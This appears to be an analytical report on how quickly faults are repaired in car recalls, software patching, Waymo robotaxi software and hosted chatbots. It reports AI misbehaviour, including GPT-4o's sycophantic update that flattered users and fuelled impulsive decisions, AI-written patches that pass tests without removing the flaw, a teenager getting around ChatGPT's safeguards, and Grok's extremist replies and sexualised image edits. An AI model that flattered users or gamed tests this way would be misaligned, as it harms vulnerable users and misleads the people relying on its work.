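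Car owners and AI users may also have different reasons for skipping a repair. Hardly anyone wants to keep an airbag that might explode, and owners who skip the repair are mostly busy, confused or hard to find. But if a repair stops a model from helping with fraud or malware, people who want that help have a reason to keep the faulty version. Much of the harm could then continue even if the completion rate is high.

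## Software security: how long patches take to spread

A software patch costs almost nothing to copy and travels over the internet, so it avoids the scarce parts and trips to the dealer that slow car recalls. But somebody still has to install it, and until then attackers can use the flaw. Security companies scan millions of computers for missing patches, so the data on how quickly patches spread is unusually good.

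### The life of a flaw

A flaw begins when a programmer makes a mistake, often years before anyone notices. The software's maker, an outside researcher or an attacker may be the one to discover it. A well-meaning researcher usually tells the maker privately and allows time for a patch, because publishing the details would inform attackers too. At disclosure, the flaw becomes public and gets a shared identifier called a CVE number. The maker releases a patch, ideally at the same time, but the people who run the software may not install it.

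Security researchers call a flaw a zero-day if attackers exploit it before a patch exists. Once a patch is released, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, so a machine whose owner doesn't install the patch may be in more danger than before.

Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) describes a bad case involving WinRAR, a file-compression program. Attackers could exploit a flaw in it 110 days before the flaw was disclosed. Organisations then took an average of 137 days to patch it, and about 15% of vulnerable systems were still unpatched after a year.

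How often attackers exploit a flaw before organisations patch it depends on which flaws one counts. Qualys, which sells security software, studied 52 flaws with well-documented histories. Attackers had exploited half of them before disclosure, and in 88% of cases they attacked before the average organisation had patched. But these were mostly famous flaws, which may be worse than usual. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers all 495 flaws that the security company VulnCheck added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 23% of them by the day the flaws were published. The median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025.

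### What a survival curve shows

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of known exploited vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers are already using. Organisations have most reason to patch these flaws. Qualys tracked them across more than 10,000 organisations, using over a billion records. Each record, or instance, is one flaw on one machine.

It presents the results as a survival curve, which shows the share of flawed installations still unpatched after each week. Medical researchers use the same kind of curve to show how many patients are still alive. Unlike an average repair time, the curve includes installations that are never patched. Suppose 100 computers have a flaw, and their owner patches 60 of them within ten days and forgets the other 40. The average repair time will be under ten days, but the curve will stop falling at 40%.

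The table gives the percentage of instances still open after CISA listed the flaw. Each year runs from November to October.

| Days since listing | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 25.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |

Patches spread much faster than car repairs. In 2025, organisations closed 65% of the instances within four weeks, while American dealers needed more than a year to repair 61% of recalled cars. But patching then slows. The share of instances still open fell by only 0.7 percentage points in the last 12 weeks of the year, and the remaining 9% is about 47 million instances. Qualys blames old systems, unclear ownership and limits on when staff may change important machines. The true tail of unpatched instances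 is probably somewhat longer, because Qualys had less time to observe flaws listed late in the year, and organisations that pay for scanning are likely to be more careful than most.

Most of the exposure comes from these slow cases. Joining the 2025 points with straight lines gives a rough estimate of the days machines spent unpatched, and about three-quarters of those days come after day 28. Attackers also remain active after that point. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* tracked 991 known exploited vulnerabilities and found that attackers tried to exploit nearly half of them almost every day. About 80% of those persistent targets were registered before 2024. If attacks on a flaw stop, the chance that they will resume within a month roughly halves after 30 days and keeps falling.

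### Why 43 days and 9 days can both be right

Verizon, a telecommunications company that also sells security services, combined data from several scanning firms and more than 13,000 organisations. In 2025 the organisations fully fixed 26% of their known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% the year before. They fixed 58% partially and left 16% untouched. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. Qualys, whose data Verizon also used, reports that the median time from detection to closure stayed at nine days.

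Verizon's median is the time an organisation takes to patch a flaw on every affected machine, while Qualys's is the time taken to patch each machine, counting only those that were eventually patched. Suppose an organisation finds a flaw on 20 machines and patches half of the remaining ones every nine days. The median time to patch a machine is nine days, but the last machine will typically take about 44.

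This also explains how organisations can close 91% of instances but fully fix only 26% of flaws. If each machine has a 9% chance of being missed, an organisation with 14 affected machines will patch all of them only about 27% of the time (0.91¹⁴). When an attacker needs only one unpatched machine, Verizon's measure, the share of flaws fully fixed, is often more relevant. In Verizon's report, 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, up from 20% a year earlier, making exploited flaws a more common starting point than stolen passwords for the first time.

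Qualys and Verizon both think results were worse in 2025 mainly because organisations had more to patch. The median organisation had 16 known exploited vulnerabilities to patch, up from 11 the year before. In Qualys's data, the number of instances grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Some of that growth came from wider scanning, but the number of organisations rose only modestly.

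Qualys concludes that organisations patched as fast as ever but had a larger backlog. This is mostly right, but the steady nine-day patching time doesn't prove it, because that figure excludes instances still open, which rose from 10.7 million to 47.1 million. The share still open a week after detection is a better measure. It rose from 58.3% to 60.2%, so organisations did slow down slightly. The increase was larger, at 8.1 percentage points, when measured from CISA's listing, and more than half of it came from organisations patching a smaller share before the listing.

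In all four years, organisations closed only about 37% to 42% of vulnerability instances in the first week after detection. Verizon suggests this may be close to the limit of current patching practices, since people have to test, approve and schedule each patch. Qualys, which sells automation, recommends much more of it.

### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

Most of these figures predate the recent surge in AI-assisted discovery of flaws. By 13 November 2026, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published that year, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). The total for all of 2025 was about 48,150. In July, APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reported a forecast of roughly 66,000 for 2026. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to AI.

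After someone finds a software flaw, its maintainers still have to fix it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, uses the company's strongest models to search for flaws in important software. By early November it had produced 37,966 findings, of which 7,349 were in a public ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that after Garrity removed duplicates and withdrawn entries from the ledger, 217 findings were marked fixed, 4,866 more had been sent to the software's maintainers, and 193 were waiting to be sent.

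That makes the share fixed about 4%, but KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that Anthropic's own dashboard lists 629 of 5,087 reported flaws as patched, or about 12%. The dashboard's figure is higher because it includes patches by maintainers who never replied to the report. Neither count includes repairs that companies such as Microsoft made to their own products. Many of the reports are also new, since 4,613 of the ledger's entries appeared after early September. Still, only 15 more were marked fixed in those two months, so the older reports weren't being fixed quickly either.

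People are the bottleneck at several points. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that its staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. The company has since sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, which shifts the checking to people who are often volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, had assessed 34 of Anthropic's reports by early November. He judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as minor ones.

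The backlog is dangerous because if one AI model can find a flaw, another probably can too. The ledger's 1,654 duplicates suggest that different searches often find the same flaws, and attackers can run such searches as well.

AI can also write patches, but so far these need careful checking. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw and didn't wrongly change how the program behaved. Few patches succeeded. Some blocked only part of the problem, and others passed the tests without removing the cause. The flaws were chosen to be hard, and newer models may do better, but a patch that passes its tests without fixing the flaw can leave systems vulnerable even if it spreads quickly.

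### The PHP emergency of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use, released emergency patches for two flaws that could let an attacker take over a web server without logging in. Researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). The affected versions went back to PHP 5.4, released in 2012, so people had been running vulnerable software for up to 14 years.

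Word of the flaws leaked before the patches were ready. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first known attempt to exploit them to 17 October. The security company OffSeq first saw an attempt on its decoy servers about 16 hours before the patches came out (*PHP2Shell in the wild*, 2026). Many website owners took their sites offline until they could install the patches. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects advice on temporary workarounds, but one PHP developer warned that only the patch would stop the attacks.

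Exploitation attempts increased soon after the release. But by 26 October, the only known successful attacks were on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, and nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. This counts in favour of fixing after discovery, since a flaw in most of the world's websites did not cause an immediate catastrophe. However, five days is a short time, and a careful intruder may go unnoticed for months.

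The new releases covered only PHP 8.2 to 8.5, while many servers run older versions. Owners of those servers had to upgrade, which can break a website, or find a version of the fix adapted for older software. On 23 November, Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that a new flaw gave attackers another way to carry out much the same attack, so even sites patched in October were vulnerable again.

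### Patches that cause outages

Installing patches in a hurry can also do harm. The Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency suffered an outage that month, and that the director of national intelligence blamed the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase had outages in the same week, but there is no evidence that the cases were linked.

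In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty automatic update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but the crashed machines couldn't download the correction, so staff had to repair many of them by hand. Sending the update to a small share of customers first would have greatly limited the damage.

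How quickly an organisation should install a patch depends on whether attackers are using the flaw it fixes. In an invented example, an untested patch has a 1% chance of causing a one-day outage, and a break-in would cause 30 days of lost work. Installing the patch at once means an expected loss of 0.01 days. If attackers are using the flaw and have a 1% chance of getting in during a week of testing, waiting means an expected loss of 0.3 days, so the organisation should install the patch at once. If the chance is only 0.01%, the expected loss from waiting is 0.003 days, and testing first is better.

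### Why most flaws do little harm

The main counterargument to these figures is that attackers exploit very few flaws. Garrity found that the number of newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 was only 1.4% of the number published, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws that researchers found with AI, so these don't seem unusually dangerous. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, about as many as in earlier periods, even though far more flaws were published.

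The 1.4% cannot be read as the chance that attackers will ever use a new flaw, because some of the exploited flaws were published years earlier and attackers may still exploit many of this year's. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, deliberately does not divide exploited flaws by published ones. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the count of published flaws without making anyone less safe. If the share held steady while the number of flaws doubled, attackers would have twice as many to use. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions to CISA's list by 27 November, up from 224 in 2025. The urgent work is therefore growing, though much more slowly than the number of published flaws.

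An organisation that can identify the dangerous flaws has to rush at most a few hundred patches a year, rather than 100,000. CISA currently recommends fixing the worst flaws within as little as three days. Organisations usually take much longer, with about 60% of instances still unfixed a week after detection.

Automatic updates avoid much of this delay. Phones and web browsers download most patches themselves, and the owner often only has to restart. This resembles Tesla's remote repair of its power windows, but it works only while the maker still supports the product and the device is online. Companies also turn off automatic updates on machines where an unexpected change could stop a factory or a hospital system, and these are often the machines that remain unpatched.

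In 2025, some organisations patched 63.7 million instances before the flaws were on CISA's warning list, 30% more than the year before. They had the same public information as everyone else but acted on early signs that attackers would want to use a flaw. These early patches still fell from 16.6% to 12.1% of all instances, because the total number of instances grew faster.

### How a fault in a model differs from a flaw in code

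A CVE number identifies a specific flaw, and its record lists the affected versions, so a scanner can often find unpatched machines by checking version numbers. AI models have version numbers too, but whether a model shows a harmful behaviour usually depends on the wording of the request and partly on chance. One version may give dangerous medical advice in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, and another in 1 of every 10,000. Someone has to decide how rare the advice must become before the fault counts as fixed, and then run enough conversations to measure how often it appears.

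Learned behaviour is also harder to repair than code, because programmers can read code and reason about what it will do. But the difference is partly one of degree, because code fixes can be incomplete too. The PHP patches left another route of attack open, and AI-written patches often miss the cause of the bug.

The low rate of exploitation is less reassuring for AI models. Most code flaws do no harm until an attacker finds and uses them, so thousands can stay unpatched without hurting anyone. But a model that encourages users' delusions does harm in ordinary use, without an attacker. Harm from such faults begins on the day of release and continues in proportion to use.

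Distributing a fix can be much easier for hosted models, though. A developer can replace a faulty version for every user within hours, with no forgotten machines left running it. Faulty versions of open-weight models can stay available in public repositories long after a better one appears.

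## Robotaxi recalls: updates that reach every car

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, owns its cars, sends them software over the internet and knows which version each one is using. It can therefore repair every car without having to contact individual owners, and its software recalls have a completion rate of 100%. If the harm continues after a recall, either the remedy doesn't fully work or something else is causing the same harm.

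American law requires a recall for a safety defect in driving software even if no car has to visit a workshop. Waymo filed six recalls between February 2024 and June 2026. They cover 13,057 vehicles in total, with many cars counted more than once.

| Filed | Vehicles | Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Misjudged the path of a pickup truck on tow, which two cars hit | Software update |
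| June 2024 | 672 | Could hit poles; one car hit a utility pole in an alley | Software and map update |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Could hit gates, chains and similar barriers | Software update |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on while a school bus was still stopped for children | Software update |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but didn't stop for floodwater on faster roads | Restricted operation, with a final remedy to follow |
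| June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove into freeway construction zones | Restricted operation, then a software update |

The first three recalls followed collisions with objects, not people. NHTSA closed its inquiry into the collisions with gates and chains in July 2025, so the remedy for those collisions probably worked well enough. The school bus remedy has a much more doubtful record.

### How a software update caused the fault

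Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of why its cars broke this rule. The cars already had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how they predicted what other vehicles were about to do. A car that had stopped for a school bus could now classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the path. Waymo had spread this fault to all its cars through the same system that lets it repair them all at once.

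Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. The same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus while children were getting off. Video of the Atlanta incident reached the news, and NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought there had very likely been other cases, according to TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

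Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release, and it reached the cars in stages between 5 and 17 November. The whole fleet therefore had the fix 56 days after the first known case and 18 days after the decision, much sooner than in an ordinary car recall. Rolling back to the previous release might have been even faster, since the fault first appeared with the August release, but it would also have undone any improvements in that release.

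### Violations before and after the update

The best count of violations comes from Austin, Texas, where the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. In November the district told Waymo it had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five of them came after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that software updates were in place. TTNews reports that in one case a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

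The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused. On 24 November the head of NHTSA's defects office asked in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), whether Waymo would pause operations and whether it planned a recall. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, 23 days after all 3,067 cars had received the update.

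The five violations after Waymo's letter are weak evidence against the remedy. The rollout began on 5 November and took nearly two weeks, so the cars involved may not have had the new software yet. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, the last from 14 November.

Later violations are harder to explain this way. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* describes a four-hour test in early December, for which the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park. Two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations in total, including one on 12 January and one on 14 January that involved a bus on a special-needs route.

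A rough calculation suggests that the update achieved less than Waymo had hoped. The first 19 violations occurred over about 13 weeks of school, or 1.5 a week, and the next five over about five weeks of school, or one a week. With numbers this small, the fall could easily be due to chance. If Waymo was running more cars in Austin by January, violations per car may have fallen further than the total did. But if the update had removed nearly all of the problem, five violations in five weeks would have been very unlikely.

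One likely reason is that the violations had more than one cause. The recall covers cars that stopped or were stopping for a bus and then moved off too early, but Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News that some cars hadn't stopped at all. Waymo's list of 12 citations is also shorter than the district's list of 19 violations, though some violations may not have led to a citation. The November update could have fixed the fault it was written for without fixing the others.

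### The remote worker who answered "No"

The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes how an empty Waymo car met a school bus just before 8 a.m. on 12 January. The bus was picking up students on the other side of the road, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop.

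The car then sent a question to a remote worker in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed.

The software had behaved correctly until a worker gave it the wrong answer and the car moved off. In the autumn, cars had moved off because the software itself calculated that they were in the way. The November update could hardly have prevented the worker's error. The board hasn't yet determined the probable cause of the incident. The worker may have had a poor view, too little time or a badly designed screen, and each would need a different remedy. Waymo could also change the software so that a car stays put when it detects an extended stop arm, whatever the worker says.

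Asking a person is a sensible safeguard when software is unsure, but it limits what software repairs can achieve. As an invented example, suppose the cars ask for help at one in 100 stopped buses and the workers wrongly tell them to go one time in 50. Every 10,000 encounters will then produce two violations on average, even if the software makes no mistakes.

NHTSA had seen that remote workers might matter. On 3 December, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it asked Waymo to describe their role and the criteria those workers used to decide whether a car could pass a stopped bus.

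### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its first inquiry with a recall query, which examines whether a remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, says that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo prepared and distributed the remedy in 18 days, but nearly a year passed before NHTSA formally began to examine whether it had worked.

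The claim that most violations followed the remedy comes from a query rather than a finding, and it could be true even if the remedy prevented many violations. The fault was widespread for about two months before the remedy was complete, while the period afterwards includes about eight months of school. If there were 10 violations a month before the remedy and three a month after it, the totals would be 20 before and 24 after. Most violations would then have followed the remedy, even though it reduced the monthly rate by 70%.

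The growth of Waymo's fleet could also have raised the later count. Its recalls covered 3,067 fifth-generation cars in December 2025 and 3,871 the following June. People were also watching more closely after the Atlanta video, which could have raised the count too. That effect would be smaller in Austin, where the district began installing its cameras in 2024, than in cities where a violation comes to light only if somebody films it.

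To judge the remedy properly, NHTSA needs the number of violations per 1,000 encounters with a stopped school bus, before and after the update. In December 2025, it asked Waymo how often each car had encountered one. Outsiders can't calculate these rates because, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out, the total number of incidents is confidential.

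### Waymo's defence

Waymo replied to the query that it had significantly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March. If Austin's cameras were still catching violations as before, this is good evidence that something worked. At January's rate of about one a week, the district would have recorded roughly 20 more violations between the end of March and early November, excluding the summer holidays. A drop to zero couldn't plausibly be due to chance, although it might be due to a change in where Waymo drives or how the district issues tickets.

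But the same claim counts against the original remedy. If the violations stopped in March, most of the incidents on NHTSA's list happened in the two months before the remedy was complete or the four months after it, and more of these happened after it than before. The monthly number therefore can't have fallen by more than half, before allowing for the growth of the fleet. This is only a rough inference, because citations aren't the same as incidents. Most likely, the November update solved part of the problem and later changes solved much more of it.

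When Waymo announced the recall, it also pointed to its wider safety record, saying that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than people at stopping for school buses. That is a low standard, because drivers of all kinds pass Austin's stopped school buses a little over 7,000 times a year, and five other vehicles passed the bus on 12 January.

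The crash record matters to what Waymo should have done in the meantime, though it doesn't show whether the remedy worked. If Waymo had taken its cars off the road for eight hours of every school day, many of its passengers would have travelled instead with human drivers, who might have hit more pedestrians. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus fault, which is reassuring but weak evidence about a harm as rare as a child's death at a bus stop. The incident with the student who was still in the road shows how such a death could happen.

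Human drivers and robotaxi fleets also improve differently. The district recorded 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year before it had its cameras, and Hafezizadeh attributes the later fall partly to fewer repeat offenders. A ticket may make one driver more careful, but ticketing Waymo changes nothing until engineers find the cause. Their correction then applies to every car.

*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo would like to keep discussing how recall procedures should work for driving software that changes over time. Waymo's concern is reasonable because recalls are designed for one defect and one remedy. By November 2026 Waymo had changed its software again, so a finding that the 2025 update was inadequate might reveal little about the cars now in service. But frequent updates are also a reason to keep measuring, because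 an update caused the fault.

### Restricting operation before the repair is ready

In two later recalls, Waymo stopped its cars from driving in the conditions where they were failing, a step it had refused to take in Austin. Such a restriction can work before anyone understands the cause of the failures, and its only downside is the trips that the cars can no longer make.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but kept going. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its whole fleet away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed on 6 May, describes these restrictions as an interim remedy, with the final one still in development.

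The construction-zone recall shows the risk of lifting a restriction too soon. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to make the cars better at detecting and responding to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding other hazards.

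The next day Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it had found and dealt with the root causes. It began sending out new software on 16 June and began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, 37 days after the second restriction began. Every driverless car had the update by 29 June. The April measures may have helped with closures like those in Phoenix but evidently didn't cover every way a car could enter a construction zone. A restriction should end when tests show that the cars can handle the whole type of situation, including cases unlike the ones that led to it.

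A similar restriction for school buses would have been harder to design, because freeways are easy to mark on a map but school buses stop on ordinary streets all over a city. The district's proposal would have ruled out service for about a third of the day. Waymo could have tried a narrower restriction, such as avoiding known bus stops at pick-up times. The flood restriction shows that it can exclude particular places at particular times. This would have protected children during the rollout and while engineers looked for other causes, with much less disruption than stopping service across Austin.

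### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla can also update its cars remotely, but the remedy in its Autopilot recall depended on how more than a million drivers behaved. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. NHTSA linked at least 13 fatal crashes to foreseeable misuse of Autopilot and concluded that it did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis, but in December 2023 it recalled just over two million cars, nearly all the Teslas on American roads. The update made warnings more prominent, added checks when automatic steering was turned on, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

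In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query because crashes had continued and its first tests of updated cars had raised concerns. It soon identified 20 crashes involving cars that had the update. Part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it, so a car could count as repaired while its driver kept using Autopilot much as before. Waymo doesn't have this problem, since passengers can't change how its cars drive.

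The 20 crashes are weak evidence by themselves, since two million cars will have some crashes however good the remedy is. Tests are more informative because engineers can compare how quickly cars with and without the update warn an inattentive driver in the same situations. But the query was still open in late 2025, about a year and a half after it began, and people were still driving with the disputed remedy.

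## Hosted chatbots: case reports of harm and repair

The provider of a hosted chatbot can log every conversation and quickly change the model for everyone, so it should be able to both notice and repair harm. In the clearest success so far, OpenAI replaced a faulty version of ChatGPT's main model within five days of starting its release.

### Five days of flattery from ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

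OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and feedback had shown OpenAI that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which reduced the problem while engineers prepared a rollback. The rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. OpenAI therefore took about three days to detect the problem and roughly two more to get the fix to every ChatGPT user.

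OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals, such as correctness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked useful by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users' ratings probably made this worse, since people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

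OpenAI's test results before release had generally looked good, but none of the tests specifically measured sycophancy. A small group of users had also tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, though they hadn't identified sycophancy as the reason. OpenAI released the update anyway, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post about OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) considers overruling these testers the company's biggest mistake.

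The trial with a small group resembled Wildavsky's advice to try the unknown in small doses. It failed because OpenAI measured whether users liked the model, and people often like flattery. A larger trial with the same measure would only have made the company more confident in the update. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good.

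A rollback removes only the faults that came with the new version. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the latest GPT-4o still gave sycophantic answers to 14.5% of prompts designed to provoke them, compared with less than 6% for GPT-5. Neither of its accounts of the April update gives a rate for the withdrawn version. The rollback evidently undid the update, but its effect on the overall level of sycophancy is unknown.

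### Suicides and delusions

The most serious harms linked to chatbots have come to light much more slowly. In March 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot on the app Chai. Later that year the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis.

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company that October. Character.AI announced new safeguards the same day, and in December it said it had built a separate model for teenagers. Serious problems remained. In September 2025 two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, published a test in which adults using accounts registered to children recorded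 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours of conversation, about one every four and a half minutes. Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chats that November, 21 months after Setzer's death.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. He died two weeks before the sycophantic update, so undoing the update could not have fixed whatever went wrong in his case. The New York Times later reported that OpenAI's leaders had started receiving strange emails in March from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The newspaper found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital, and three died.

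Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. They alleged that the company's monitoring software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but nobody had intervened. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safeguards. Both accounts could be true. A flag shortens the detection delay only if it reaches someone who can act on it or triggers a useful automatic response.

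On the day the lawsuit was filed, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls on 29 September and an updated model on 3 October. In November, plaintiffs in seven more lawsuits claimed that ChatGPT had contributed to suicides or delusions.

The best published evidence for the October remedy comes from OpenAI's own tests. On conversations about suicide and self-harm that OpenAI had chosen because they were hard, the new model behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, up from 77%. That would mean about 60% fewer bad answers on these conversations. But an outside test published the same month by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 53% of 120 prompts about subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, compared with 43% for GPT-4o. The difference between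 the models could be due to chance, though, and OpenAI objected that the test had not used the updated ChatGPT.

None of these tests measured whether fewer people died. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, or about 1.2 million of the 800 million it had at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. If ChatGPT's users died by suicide at the worldwide rate of about 9 in 100,000 a year, around 1,400 would die each week, for many different reasons. A model that raised or lowered that rate by 1% would change the weekly number of deaths by only about 14.

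In a court case, a transcript can show what the chatbot wrote before someone came to harm, which is evidence of a kind doctors lacked with rofecoxib. It can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot. Some users credit chatbots with keeping them alive, and such cases are even less likely than cases of harm to reach a court or a newspaper.

### Grok's repeated failures

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, often replies to people in public on the social network X, so thousands can see a bad answer within minutes. In May 2025, Grok started bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring.

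On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI suspended its text replies on X and deleted posts, then apologised four days later. The company said that a change to the code around the model, active for 16 hours, had restored old instructions, including one not to fear offending people who are politically correct, and had made Grok more likely to echo extremist posts. xAI removed the code.

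xAI launched Grok 4 the next day and had to correct it within a week. When users asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the web, found jokes about the earlier scandal and answered "MechaHitler". xAI changed the system prompt again. Between August and October 2025, the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, ran more than 25,000 chats with six leading models. Grok came last, scoring 21 out of 100 for recognising and countering antisemitic and extremist material, while the best model scored 80. The test covered a much wider range of behaviour than the July fault, so Grok's low score doesn't mean that the fault came back. But it does suggest that xAI's repairs left Grok poor at rejecting the ideas it had been repeating.

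The failure with images was larger and lasted longer. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that Grok would edit photographs of women on X to remove their clothes, usually leaving them in underwear or a bikini. The practice became widespread after X made image editing easier in late December. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. At that rate, each day's delay in fixing the problem meant about 270,000 more images. The researchers didn't see the prompts, so they couldn't tell how many images came from photographs of real people.

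On 9 January 2026 xAI limited Grok image requests on X to paying users, but the restriction didn't cover Grok's separate app. On 14 January X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users.

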